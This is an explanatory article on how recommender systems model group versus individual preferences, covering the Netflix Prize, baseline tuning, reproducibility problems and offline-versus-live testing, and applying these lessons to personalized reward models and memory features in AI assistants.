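# Population and individual preference models: what recommender systems have learned and what carries over to AI assistants

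## How a system can model a crowd or a person

A recommender system is software that chooses or ranks items, such as films, news stories or products, for its users. Engineers have built these systems since the 1990s, using two kinds of model. A population model makes the same prediction about an item for every user. An individual model makes predictions that depend on the system's data about each user. Designers of AI assistants face the same choice. An assistant's principal, the person it works for, may want something different from what most people want, and the designer has to decide how much weight to give each.

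Suppose a new subscriber to a film service gives five stars each to two war films and a submarine thriller, and two stars each to two romantic comedies. The highest-rated film in the catalogue is a romantic comedy. A population model recommends it to her, as it does to everyone, based on many other people's ratings. An individual model recommends a war film based on her five ratings. Either can be wrong, because other subscribers may not share her taste and her two low ratings may reflect two bad evenings. Much of the technical work on recommenders concerns how to weigh these two kinds of evidence.

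### The table of users and items

Engineers picture the service's data as a table with a row for each user, a column for each item, and a rating in each cell where the user has rated the item. Nearly all the cells are empty. The film company Netflix released a well-known example for a public competition. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) describes it as containing more than 100 million ratings by about half a million customers on 17,770 films. The full table would have almost nine billion cells, so the ratings fill just over 1% of them. The average customer rated about 200 films. In a catalogue of that size, the new subscriber's row has five ratings and 17,765 blanks.

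The entries in a user-item table come in two kinds. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) uses "explicit feedback" for what users deliberately report, such as star ratings or a press of a thumbs-up button. "Implicit feedback" is behaviour from which a system can infer a preference, such as purchases, browsing, searches and mouse movements. A log of behaviour fills the table more densely than ratings do because it records whether or not each user watched each film. But a user who did not watch a film may dislike it or may never have come across it. Koren and colleagues therefore attach a confidence to each entry. A repeated purchase more probably reflects taste than a single one, which may have another cause, such as buying a gift.

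Explicit ratings have faults too. Koren found that the average Netflix rating jumped from about 3.4 stars to above 3.6 in early 2004, and he notes that three stars from the same person may mean neutrality in one year and dissatisfaction in another.

One way to fill in the blanks is to describe the items. Koren and colleagues give the example of the Music Genome Project, in which a trained analyst scores each song on hundreds of musical characteristics, so that a service can match songs to a listener's profile. Collaborative filtering dispenses with the descriptions and predicts one user's preferences from the recorded preferences of many users. In its simplest form the system takes three films that a user, Joe, likes, finds other users who liked the same three, and counts what else those users liked. If all of them liked *Saving Private Ryan* and only two liked *Dune*, it recommends *Saving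 Private Ryan* first. Another version compares columns instead of rows: two films are neighbours if the same people tend to rate them alike, and the system predicts Joe's rating of one from his ratings of its neighbours. (A later refinement, matrix factorization, describes each user and each item by a short list of learned numbers.)

Collaborative filtering produces an individual model, although almost all of its data come from other people. It uses their data to make predictions about one user that it would not make about another. Because it relies on matching users or items by their data, it works poorly when a user or item has little or no data, which is known as the cold start problem.

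### How designers score a recommender

For predicted ratings, the usual measure is the root mean squared error, or RMSE. The tester hides some known ratings, has the system predict them, and computes

RMSE = √[ (1/N) × Σ (s − ŝ)² ]

where s is a rating that a user really gave, ŝ is the prediction for it, and N is the number of hidden ratings. Lower is better. The squaring makes large errors count for more than small ones. Two predictions that each miss by one star give an RMSE of 1; one perfect prediction and one that misses by two stars give about 1.41, though the average miss is the same.

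Subscribers, however, see only a short list of recommendations, not predicted ratings for the whole catalogue, and the hit rate measures the quality of that list directly. The tester hides one item that each user is known to have chosen, has the system produce a list of, say, ten items for each user, and calculates the share of users whose list includes their hidden item. If 3,000 out of 10,000 lists do, the hit rate at ten is 0.30. RMSE and the hit rate can rank the same systems differently, because RMSE includes errors on films that would never come near the top of anyone's list. RMSE also covers only films that people chose to watch and rate, while the hit rate tests whether the system can predict what people choose. Koren reports that the RMSE values of the Netflix competitors lay in a narrow range, and he cites evidence that small gains within it can still noticeably improve the few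 recommendations at the top.

Both measures are used in offline tests, which replay logged data. Koren's test set contained over 1.4 million ratings, and each user's test ratings came later than their training ratings, so the system had to predict future ratings, as it would in use. Offline tests cost little and put no users at risk, but the log covers only films that subscribers had come across, often because an earlier recommender had displayed them. If a new system suggests an excellent film that a subscriber was never shown, the suggestion counts as a miss in the hit rate. The log also doesn't show whether a subscriber would have found a film without a recommendation.

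A live experiment, or A/B test, answers those questions by randomly assigning subscribers to the old system or the new one and comparing the results. It takes weeks, exposes real people to a system that may be worse, and still requires an outcome to compare. The most readily available outcome is engagement, meaning behaviour a platform can log, such as clicks, watch time and return visits.

### The same choice in a language-model assistant

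Unlike a film service, which has a fixed catalogue, an assistant writes a new answer each time. Usually no other user has rated that exact answer, so the system cannot look up what similar people thought of it and needs a model that scores answers from their text.

On the population side there are two layers. The first is pretraining, in which developers train a model to predict text drawn from very many authors; Sampson and Bogen (2025), in *It’s (Getting) Personal*, name the open internet, social media, academic databases and the public domain as sources. The second layer is the reward model, a model trained on human comparisons that scores a language model's answers. Developers show raters a prompt and two answers, record which answer each rater prefers, and fit the scores with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model:

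P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(x,y) − r(x,y′))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the two answers, r is the score, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and two points about 88%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 7 and 6 give the same probability as scores of 2 and 1. Developers choose the model's parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

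The formula has no term for the rater. In the film service example, this is equivalent to merging all the rows of the table into one. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) compare this to assuming a single user whose preferences equal the population's average. They add that the average is a good guide only if the raters resemble the people who will use the system.

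In one illustration, 51% of people prefer the first answer to a subjective question and 49% prefer the second. A system that always gives the first answer leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, while one that alternates in proportion leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. The Bradley-Terry model turns this split into a score difference of about 0.04, which is close to zero. It would produce the same difference if every person were almost indifferent between the two answers. An individual model could in principle satisfy everyone in the divided population, but it could add almost nothing in the indifferent one.

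The direct remedy is to let the score depend on the user as well, as r(x,y,u), so that

P(u prefers y to y′) = sigmoid(r(x,y,u) − r(x,y′,u))

This needs little extra data, just a label on each comparison showing who made it, and the label can be anonymous. In Barreto and colleagues' version, the system learns a set of answer features that all users share and, for each user, weights for how much that person values each one. This is closely related to matrix factorization. They also prove that a system that chooses an answer after learning who the user is does at least as well, on average, as one that has to choose beforehand. The proof assumes that the system has the user's preferences right, but with only five ratings it will often get them wrong. Their experiments used simulated raters, and reward models in place of raters, so the evidence that the method works on individual people is still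 indirect.

### How assistants personalize in late 2026

The leading products personalize mainly by storing information about the user and supplying the relevant parts to a model that everyone shares. In May 2025, Sampson and Bogen listed the available ways to personalize: the user's own prompt, the earlier conversation, standing instructions, long-term memory, retrieval from documents, profiles inferred from behaviour, account settings, and further training of the model itself. They found that developers used further training mostly for groups of users or specialist domains, not for single people. A shared model combined with a user's information still counts as an individual model, since two users can get different answers to the same question.

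According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Users write custom instructions themselves, while memory builds up across conversations. At its launch in April 2024, the memory feature mostly stored a note only on a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a later change to a background process that reviews many past chats and writes an updated summary. The technology site Thurrott dates the newest version to June 2026.

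In OpenAI's own evaluation, adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. OpenAI checks, for example, whether a user who has mentioned being vegetarian gets vegetarian suggestions when asking for meal plans. This offline test, which the company designed and scored, measures whether answers respect a preference the user has already expressed. It doesn't measure whether the software can infer the right preference for someone who never stated it.

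Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a list of topics that Claude saves during conversation and that the user can read, edit or delete. Memory is on by default for individual plans. It excludes health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in, and it always excludes some information, such as government ID numbers.

Of the three assistants, Google's Gemini comes closest to using the same data as a recommender. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) announced a beta feature in the United States that lets users connect their Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube accounts. Google confirms that the YouTube connection includes viewing history, so the data used to rank a person's videos can also shape the assistant's answers. Gemini's personalization is less widely available than that of the other two. *Qué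 sabe de ti tu asistente de IA*, a Spanish news article published by OKDiario in November 2026, reports that Gemini's memory of the user was still open only to paying adult subscribers in the United States, although anyone could add custom instructions.

### Whose preferences, and which signal

A system can model the preferences of a population or of one person. It can learn those preferences from what people deliberately tell it or infer them from their behaviour. Either kind of model can use either signal, though discussions of personalization often treat the two choices as one.

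| | Stated on purpose | Inferred from behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Population model** | Chart of the best-rated films; reward model fitted to pooled comparisons | Chart of the most-watched films |
| **Individual model** | Recommendations from a user's own star ratings; custom instructions | Recommendations from a user's own viewing history; memories inferred from chats |

Memory in assistants falls mostly in the lower right-hand cell, or did until recently. UNIAN's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача*, a Ukrainian news report, covers a study from the ACM Web Conference 2026 that examined the data archives of 80 ChatGPT users. The archives contained 2,050 stored memories, 96% of which the system had created without the user's direct involvement. One user asked for bands similar to Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user loves Nirvana. That may well be true, but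 the user never said it, and a person shopping for a friend would type the same request. The data predate OpenAI's 2026 changes, which rely even more on inference from past chats.

Koren notes that several members of a household may share one Netflix account, so one row of the ratings table can mix several people's tastes. An assistant with a shared login has the same problem. A user's chats can also inform both a model of the crowd and a model of that person. If a ChatGPT user leaves the model-improvement setting on, OpenAI may use their chats and remembered information to improve its models for everyone, while memory uses the same chats to personalize that user's answers. The two uses have separate settings, and Exame's *ChatGPT, Gemini e Claude agora lembram de você* (2026) warns that turning memory off does not necessarily change a user's permissions for training.

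It matters most to keep the questions apart when comparing two systems. Suppose the film service replaces its chart of best-rated films with a feed fitted to each subscriber's viewing time, and subscribers then watch more but say they are less satisfied. The service has changed both the model and the signal, so it cannot tell which caused the drop in satisfaction. To find out, it would also have to test a chart based on viewing time and a personal feed based on ratings.

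## Building the population baseline and testing it fairly

A designer who wants to know what an individual model adds has to compare it with a good population model. The Netflix competition shows how much a simple baseline can achieve. Koren (2009), in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, gives the starting formula:

b_ui = μ + b_u + b_i

Here μ is the average of all ratings, b_u is the amount by which user u tends to rate above or below that average, and b_i is the corresponding amount for film i. In Koren's example, the average rating is 3.7 stars, viewers tend to rate *Titanic* 0.5 stars above the average, and Joe tends to rate films 0.3 stars below it. The baseline prediction for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars. To find b_u and b_i, Koren minimizes the squared errors on the known ratings plus a penalty on large values of b_u and b_i. The penalty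 keeps the estimate for a film with few ratings close to the average.

He then let both adjustments change over time. Films go in and out of favour slowly, so he divided the six years of data into 30 periods of about ten weeks and gave each film a separate adjustment in each period. Users change faster, and one person's ratings on a single day tend to cluster around one value, perhaps because of mood or a shared account. Koren therefore gave each user a gradual drift and a separate adjustment for every day on which they rated something, about 40 days for the average user. A further factor accounted for some people using more of the rating scale than others.

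| Predictor | RMSE |
|---|---|
| User and film averages that change over time | 0.9605 |
| The same, with each user's rating scale | 0.9555 |
| Cinematch, Netflix's own system | 0.9514 |
| The same baseline, with the number of ratings the user gave that day | 0.9278 |
| Winning entry, 2009 | 0.8554 |

The biggest improvement came from an observation by another team, Pragmatic Theory, that the number of ratings a user gives on a particular day helps to predict those ratings. Koren added an adjustment for each film that depends on this number, and the error fell by 0.0277. *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* (Rendle, Zhang and Koren, 2019) notes that competitors regarded a difference of 0.01 as large. The leading score took a year to fall from 0.8712 to 0.8616.

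Koren hypothesizes that people who rate many films in one sitting work from memory. They tend to remember a popular film if they loved it and forget it if they disliked it, so in bulk sessions it collects mostly high ratings. Notoriously bad films collect mostly low ones for the same reason. This fits his finding that most of the benefit disappears once a model includes each user's taste in films. If he is right, the count reflects which films people choose to rate, and he suggests treating it as noise when making recommendations. A service preparing tonight's list also can't know how many films a subscriber will rate today.

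### Why an accurate baseline can't personalize

The final version of this baseline predicts ratings about 2.5% more accurately than Cinematch did. But Koren warns that a baseline predictor, however accurate, cannot personalize recommendations on its own, because it leaves out every interaction between a user and a film.

Suppose a second film has a b_i of 0.2. The simple formula predicts that Joe will give *Titanic* 3.9 stars and the second film 3.6. For Ann, who tends to rate 0.4 above the average, it predicts 4.6 and 4.3. If the service sorted its catalogue by these predictions, Joe and Ann would see identical lists, because b_u shifts all of a user's predictions by the same amount. The later refinements can change the order slightly by accounting for how many films a person rates in a day, but that number is unrelated to what the person likes.

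In effect, the baseline models rating habits for each individual but taste only for the population as a whole. Koren used it mainly to remove the effects of harsh graders, widely liked films and days when a person rated lower than usual, so that other models could learn tastes from what remained. A lower RMSE is therefore evidence of more accurate prediction but not of useful personalization, since a team could beat Cinematch by learning little more than who grades strictly.

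### Popularity as the baseline for short lists

Recommenders that output a short list are usually compared with a popularity baseline, which shows everyone the most popular items. Researchers often build this baseline badly. Ji, Sun and Zhang (2020), in *A Re-visit of the Popularity Baseline in Recommender Systems*, looked at 12 conference papers and six software toolkits and found that popularity generally meant the number of interactions in the whole training set. MovieLens, the public collection of film ratings they used, covers 20 years, so a count over the full period favours films that were popular long ago. It can also recommend films released after the user had stopped visiting, which cannot match anything the user rated.

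Ji and colleagues hid each user's last rating and tested on the 29,431 hidden ratings from the final five years. The conventional count placed the hidden film in its top ten for 4.6% of users. A count of only the ratings from the month before each user's last visit did so for 8.5%. Across four measures, the one-month count improved on the conventional one by 70% to 83%. A six-month count that gave older ratings less weight did about as well. Everyone who visits at the same moment still gets the same list, so none of this gain comes from personalization.

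The recent-popularity list worked best for the least active users in the data, those with 20 to 34 ratings. People who had rated many films followed popular taste less closely. So even if personalization does better on average, the list may still be hard to beat for light users.

*Take a Fresh Look at Recommender Systems from an Evaluation Standpoint* (Sun, 2023) examined how common the fault was in 88 papers from the ACM Recommender Systems conference (RecSys) between 2020 and 2022. It found that 59.1% split their data without a timeline shared by all users, and 26% used a popularity baseline. Without a shared timeline, researchers can't count what was popular at the time of a prediction. The same mistake gives individual models an advantage, because they train on other users' later ratings and so learn about films that did not exist on the date of the prediction. Sun attributes the practice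 to researchers wanting a fair comparison in which every method learned from the same training set.

Ji and colleagues compared popularity methods only with one another, so their result doesn't show whether a better baseline would beat an individual model. Jing, Zhou and Zhang (2023) made that comparison in *Capturing Popularity Trends*. Their system predicts which items are about to become popular, using each item's recent history, its age, the season and details such as genre, and recommends the same items to everyone. On three datasets it matched or beat leading personalized methods. On ratings from the Chinese film site Douban, it roughly doubled the best competitor's score on NDCG, a measure like the hit rate that gives more credit when the right item is nearer the top. Even a plain list of recently popular films beat all the personalized methods there. Adding the trend predictor to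 personalized methods improved all of them, and the predictor's own lists overlapped little with those of the best personalized method. The two kinds of model seem to pick up different things, at least in markets where interest in a new item fades within months. The size of the margin is somewhat uncertain, though, because the inventors of the new method also ran the competing ones.

### New methods that lost to old ones

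Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2021), in *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, investigated how much such comparisons can mislead. They searched six leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 and found 26 papers that proposed a neural network for producing recommendation lists. They could obtain working code and data for 12 of these. They reran each of the 12 methods on the datasets and measures from its original paper, alongside older methods that they had tuned carefully. These included a popularity list, methods that look for similar users or items, simple linear models and matrix factorization.

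The older methods outperformed 11 of the 12 neural ones. In eight cases, simple techniques such as finding similar users or items were enough. The one clear exception, Mult-VAE, beat all the older methods on only one dataset. On the Epinions dataset, recommending the most popular items to everyone beat every personalized technique. One neural method had looked strong there, which Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues attribute to its favoring popular items more than its rivals did.

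Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that the most common problem was uneven tuning. Researchers tuned their own method at length but gave the baselines default settings, or settings copied from a paper that had used other data. In several cases the published code also used results on the test data to decide when to stop training, which gives the new method an unfair advantage. Long training times probably added to the neglect of baselines. A well-known neural method took four hours to train on one MovieLens dataset, while a more accurate linear model took about 12 seconds. They stress that almost none of these problems are specific to neural networks.

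Rendle and colleagues found the same neglect in rating prediction, on a MovieLens set of ten million ratings. Other researchers had used Bayesian matrix factorization as a baseline and reported an error of 0.8197, among the worst results published. Rendle and colleagues set up the same method carefully and got 0.7633, marginally better than the 0.7634 achieved by the best newer method from five years of publications. Adding time effects and information about who had rated what, much of it known since the Netflix competition, reduced the error to 0.7485.

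The usual safeguards had not caught the poor tuning. One paper reported a standard deviation of 0.0004 for the badly tuned baseline, which made its results look precise. But that figure measures only how much the results vary when the same setup is repeated, and the error due to poor tuning was more than a hundred times larger. Rerunning the original code would not have exposed it either, since that would have reproduced the same setup. The Netflix competition did better because it rewarded a low error however a team achieved it. Teams kept returning to plain matrix factorization, and its reported error fell from 0.9094 to 0.8985.

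Practice has since improved, but only in part. RecSys opened a track for reproducibility studies in 2020. Said and Bellogín (2026), in *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems*, reviewed the 51 papers it accepted through 2025, including two in 2020 and 22 in 2025. They conclude that these papers have made research more transparent and better documented, but rely on the same few datasets, algorithms and test procedures as the rest of the field. For 2026, the organizers narrowed the track again and asked for studies that go beyond rerunning earlier experiments. More researchers now share code, which makes weak baselines easier to find, but someone still has to tune them.

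### When offline and live tests disagree

Even a well-tuned baseline can do well in offline tests and poorly with real users. *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch* (Garcin et al., 2014) compared several recommenders on a Swiss news site, first on logged data and then with real readers. Recommending the most popular stories was the best strategy offline but the worst live. A method that profiled readers in real time, based on what they were reading, raised the click-through rate by up to 35% and made visits 2.5 times as long.

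This is probably because the front page displays the popular stories. They therefore collect many clicks in the log, but a reader who has just come from the front page gains nothing from seeing them again as recommendations.

Some population models can do well live. The organizers of NewsREEL, a competition in which research teams served recommendations to readers of real news sites, supplied a baseline that recommended whatever other users had requested most recently. *Benchmarking News Recommendations* describes this strategy as "simple, but powerful". It ignores the individual reader but keeps up with the news minute by minute. The two results come from different sites and different comparisons, so they don't show how much recency explains the difference.

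Maksai, Garcin and Faltings (2015), in *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics*, tried to predict live results from logged data by combining offline accuracy with measures of how varied the recommendations are, how much of the catalogue they cover and how often they pleasantly surprise users. Sun, citing a standard handbook, gives offline tests the more modest job of weeding out unsuitable methods so that only a few need live testing.

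### The generic reward model as baseline

For an assistant, the counterpart of the popularity chart is a generic reward model, which ignores who the user is. The b_u term from the Netflix formula cancels out because only the difference between two scores counts. A model therefore cannot improve its predictions by learning how strictly someone grades rather than what they like.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how well a generic model can do. It contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user, on arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, or society and culture. Each question comes with about five criteria that describe what that user wants from an answer. A language model, Gemini-3-Flash, wrote two answers to each question, one to meet the criteria and one to avoid them. A reward model passes an item if it gives the higher score to the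 answer that meets the criteria, so guessing would give 50%.

Ma and colleagues ran 17 generic reward models, including general-purpose assistants acting as judges, without any information about the user.

| Judge | Knows about the user | Accuracy, lowest to highest across the three subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest generic model (InternLM2, 1.8 billion parameters) | Nothing | 48.5–59.0% |
| Strongest generic model (Gemini-3-Flash) | Nothing | 72.4–75.9% |
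| Gemini-3-Flash with the criteria | The user's exact criteria | 97.8–99.1% |

Most of the generic models scored between 60% and 75%, well above chance. Ma and colleagues attribute this to overlap between what one user wants and what nearly everyone wants. In one example, a user with a problem at work wanted advice on communicating with a supervisor. One answer encouraged a structured conversation, while the other focused on technical details. Most people would prefer the first, so a model can choose it without knowing who asked.

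The human ratings suggest another reason. Annotators scored every answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, and separately for how well it met the user's criteria. On the user's criteria, the chosen answers scored about 4.9 and the rejected ones about 1.5. The rejected answers also scored lower on every general measure, by 0.27 to 0.67 points, with the largest gap in helpfulness on society and culture, although Ma and colleagues regard the two sets as similar in general quality. An answer that deliberately avoids what the user asked for is probably slightly worse for anyone, and a generic model can detect that.

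Style also helps a little. A simple classifier that used only the frequency of common words such as "the" and "of" picked the right answer up to 65% of the time. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that style alone is not enough. They also report that rewriting all the answers in different words changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 percentage points, which suggests that the models respond to content. Still, several of the full reward models scored close to 65%, so their accuracy above 50% may not all come from an understanding of human preferences.

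The judge in the last row of the table received the same criteria that the writer had followed, so its score shows that the two answers are easy to tell apart, but not how consistently real people would choose between them. The gap of more than 20 points is room for improvement on this test, but the gap for actual users may be much smaller.

A personalized reward model has to beat a baseline of about 76%, not 50%. Ma and colleagues trained several personalized methods on a separate set of human comparisons, and none reached 76%. When they used a language model with three billion parameters, a plain Bradley-Terry model scored 69% to 71% without a summary of the user's history and 68% to 69% with one. It beat all four methods designed for personalization, with or without the summary. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the Bradley-Terry model's score fell to between 58% and 61%, and two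 of the personalized methods beat it on two of the three subjects.

This looks much like the recommender results, where an old method does well when it suits the setup and badly when it doesn't. Two things weaken the comparison. The plain model may not be strictly generic, because the paper's description of its training setup suggests that it received some user context even in the "without" version. The personalized methods were also at a disadvantage, because they normally learn from many questions per user and the benchmark has only one per user. One of them, PAL, scored close to 50% after Ma and colleagues replaced its per-user weights with a shared predictor.

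Adding information about the user can even make a model less accurate. When Ma and colleagues gave the generic models each user's raw question history, accuracy fell because the models had never learned to use it. A separate model that first turned the history into a list of likely criteria restored the lost accuracy and often improved on the original score. A personalized system that beats only its own version with the raw history may therefore still be worse than the generic model with no history.

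The benchmark also raises the earlier question of whether offline results predict live ones. Ma and colleagues had a small language model write 16 answers to each question, let a reward model choose one, and used another language model to grade the choice against the user's criteria. They then compared how six reward models ranked on this exercise and on the benchmark. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.26. It was 0.37 when they used the reward models to train the small model instead. For two earlier benchmarks, the correlations were 0.14 or below. The reward model with the best average on the new benchmark was also the best in use, but the InternLM2 model in the first row of the table, the weakest on the benchmark, came second in both exercises. With only six models and no real users, this is weak evidence that a higher score means a better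 assistant.

Recency also matters for assistants, because generic models improve quickly, even though what people want from an explanation probably changes more slowly than which films are popular. The strongest generic models in the test date from late 2025 and early 2026, and their developers have since released newer versions. A personalized system that beat the older models may not beat the current ones.

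### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. Give the generic model the same tuning effort as the personalized one, and publish the settings tried for both.
2. Build both on the same underlying model and the same training comparisons, so that information about the user is the only difference. Add the best generic model currently available as a second opponent.
3. Choose settings and stopping points on separate validation data, and use the test data once.
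4. Split the data by date, so that neither system learns from anything that happened after the moment of prediction.
5. Run the personalized model with another user's profile. If it scores just as well, the gain has nothing to do with the person.
6. Report results separately for users with little history and users with a lot.
7. Score the order in which each system ranks the options, since a model can predict ratings accurately and still rank everything the same way for everybody.
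8. Test the finalists with real users, and count only what they would not have found or received without the personalized system.

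## Measuring how much an individual model could add

Beating a good baseline shows that an individual model adds something, but not how much more a better model could add, or whether any model could add enough to be worth building. The possible gain depends on how much people's preferences differ and how consistent each person is, since no system can reliably predict a choice that the same person might make differently next week. Researchers have tried to estimate both the differences and the consistency for film ratings and, more recently, for choices between a language model's answers.

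### Splitting up the variation in Netflix ratings

*Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) lists the errors of many methods on the Netflix data. Always guessing the overall average rating gives an RMSE of 1.1296. Comparing squared RMSEs shows how much of the variation in ratings each improvement accounts for. The squared RMSE falls from 1.276 for the overall average to 0.861 for Koren's most detailed baseline (RMSE 0.9278) and 0.732 for the winning entry.

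| Part of the variation | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| User and film averages, with their changes over time | 0.415 | 33% |
| Personal taste for particular films | 0.129 | 10% |
| Not explained by the winning entry | 0.732 | 57% |

The best system in the competition therefore explained less than half of the variation, and about three quarters of what it explained came from a baseline that can't personalize.

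The 10% depends on the choice of baseline. Fixed averages have an RMSE of 0.9841 and explain 24% of the variation, which leaves 19% for everything else the winners added, including changes over time as well as taste. Koren's detailed baseline probably captures some taste, which would make the 10% too low, because most of the benefit from counting how many ratings a user gave that day disappears once a model accounts for what the user likes. The winners' gain from taste is probably between 10% and 19%.

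The figures also come from two different samples of held-out ratings, but this matters little. Netflix split the samples at random, and predicting each film's average rating gives nearly the same RMSE on both (1.0528 and 1.0540).

### How a tenth of the variation can decide the order

Koren and Bell, in *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, write the personal prediction as the baseline plus one more term:

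r̂_ui = μ + b_i + b_u + q_i·p_u

The numbers in q_i describe the film, such as how much action it has, and the numbers in p_u describe how much the user cares about each characteristic. Their product is positive when the film suits the user and negative when it doesn't.

In the earlier example, the baseline predicted that Joe would give *Titanic* 3.9 stars and a second film 3.6. If the taste term is −0.2 for *Titanic* and +0.3 for the second film, the predictions become 3.7 and 3.9. Both changes are small compared with the typical error of 0.86 stars, but together they change which film is recommended.

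Most of the variation in the table does not affect the order of a user's recommendations. The user's average shifts all of that user's predictions by the same amount, and no model can use the unexplained part. Only the film averages and the taste term can put one film above another. Film averages alone explain about 0.168 of the 1.276, so the taste term's 0.129 is more than 40% of the variation that affects the ranking.

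Taste matters most when films have similar averages. A variance of 0.129 corresponds to a typical taste adjustment of about 0.36 stars up or down. If these adjustments follow a bell curve and are independent from film to film, about 46% of users will reverse the order of two films whose averages differ by 0.05 stars. Only about 2% will do so when the averages differ by a full star. Real tastes are not independent, since someone who likes one war film often likes another, so the effect is smaller for similar films. A service choosing ten films out of thousands is mostly choosing among films with close averages.

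The ratings probably also understate how much tastes differ. Koren and Bell point out that users choose which films to rate. A person who hates horror films seldom watches one, so their low opinion of most horror films never enters the data. But a recommender has to choose from the full catalogue.

Even where people disagree, a model may not be able to predict who will like what. *Netflix Prize* (Slee, 2009) compares the errors in the contest's winning predictions film by film. The comedy *Napoleon Dynamite*, with 116,362 ratings, had an RMSE of 1.1934, the highest of any film with more than 50,000 ratings. One leading competitor had reported a similar error for it while the contest was still running. Other films that competitor found hard to predict, such as *Fahrenheit 9/11* and *Lost in Translation*, also tended to divide audiences. An individual model would be most useful for such films,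 but the best one available in 2009 could not reliably predict who would like them.

### The limit set by people's inconsistency

The unexplained 57% may be taste that the models failed to learn, or variation that no model could predict. Feuerverger and colleagues lean toward the second explanation. They argue that people do not repeat their ratings exactly, which limits the accuracy of any recommender, and that the 10% improvement Netflix asked for now looks close to the best possible on these data. The contest results fit this view. More than 50,000 people entered, and the two best teams had nearly identical errors on the final test, 0.856704 and 0.856714.

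The idea predates the competition. *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2004) reports that many researchers' newest algorithms had an average error of 0.73 stars on film ratings, and that well-tuned algorithms all performed about equally well. It suggests that the field might be reaching a "magic barrier" to accuracy caused by natural variation in people's ratings.

But a plateau is weak evidence of a limit, because competing teams may all be missing the same thing. For example, Rendle and colleagues found that long-known time effects helped an old method beat the newer ones on MovieLens.

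A more direct method is to ask the same people to rate the same items again. The 2004 review cites *Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* (Hill, Stead and colleagues, 1995), an early paper on using like-minded people's choices as a guide, which included such a test. Suppose each rating is a person's settled opinion plus random variation with variance σ². Two ratings of the same film by the same person then differ only because of the random variation, and the average squared difference between them is 2σ². Half that average is σ², and σ is the lowest RMSE any recommender could achieve.

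Suppose that 100 people re-rate a film, and 60 give the same rating, 32 move by one star and 8 move by two. The average squared difference is (32 × 1 + 8 × 4)/100 = 0.64, so σ² is half of that, 0.32, and the lowest possible RMSE is about 0.57. Inconsistency would account for all of the winning entry's mean squared error of 0.732 only if the average squared difference were about 1.46, meaning that a person's two ratings of the same film typically differ by about 1.2 stars. If people are more consistent than that, some of the 57% is taste or circumstance that a better model might still learn.

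Several things make people inconsistent. According to Slee, a competitor named Gavin Potter found that a viewer who has just rated several films highly tends to rate the next one highly too. The same person might give *Blade Runner* five stars after three good films and three or four stars after a run of bad ones. Koren's adjustment for each day on which a user rated something captures similar effects, but his model sets it to zero when predicting a rating on a new date, because nobody knows in advance what mood the user will be in.

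The delay between the two ratings also affects the result. After a day, people may remember their earlier rating and repeat it, which makes them look more consistent than they are. After a year, their taste may have changed, which makes them look less consistent. Retesting after several delays would help separate the effects of memory and changing taste.

### Room for personalization

The same reasoning applies to choices between an assistant's answers. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) define room for personalization as the gap between the accuracy of a reward model that pools everyone's choices and the consistency of individual users, which limits how accurate any model could be. If a pooled model predicts 75% of choices correctly and people are consistent enough to allow 90%, the room is 15 percentage points.

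A game described by Barreto and colleagues shows how disagreement and consistency combine. In each round, a player picks one of two answers, and the game then draws a user at random and scores a point if the user prefers that answer. Let z(h) be the probability that user h prefers the first answer. A player who must choose before knowing the user can do no better than

max(E[z(h)], 1 − E[z(h)])

where E is the average over all users. A player who finds out who the user is before choosing can expect

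E[max(z(h), 1 − z(h))]

Suppose 51% of users favor the first of two answers, 49% favor the second, and each person picks their favorite 90% of the time. Users then choose the first answer 0.51 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.1 = 50.8% of the time, so a population model is right about 51% of the time. A perfect individual model is right 90% of the time. If 90% of users favor the first answer, the population model is right 82% of the time, and the individual model is still right 90% of the time.

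| Users who favor the first answer | How often each user picks their favorite | Population model | Individual model | Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 90% | 51% | 90% | 39 points |
| 70% | 90% | 66% | 90% | 24 points |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 90% | 8 points |
| 90% | 70% | 66% | 70% | 4 points |

In each row, the room equals the share of users in the minority multiplied by (2c − 1), where c is how often users pick their favorite. Personalization therefore adds little if nearly everyone agrees or if people choose almost at random.

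The two rows where the population model scores 66% quantify the earlier contrast between divided and indifferent users. Votes split 66 to 34 in both. An individual model could add up to 24 points where three in ten people want something different from the rest, and up to 4 points where nine in ten want the same thing but often choose the other answer.

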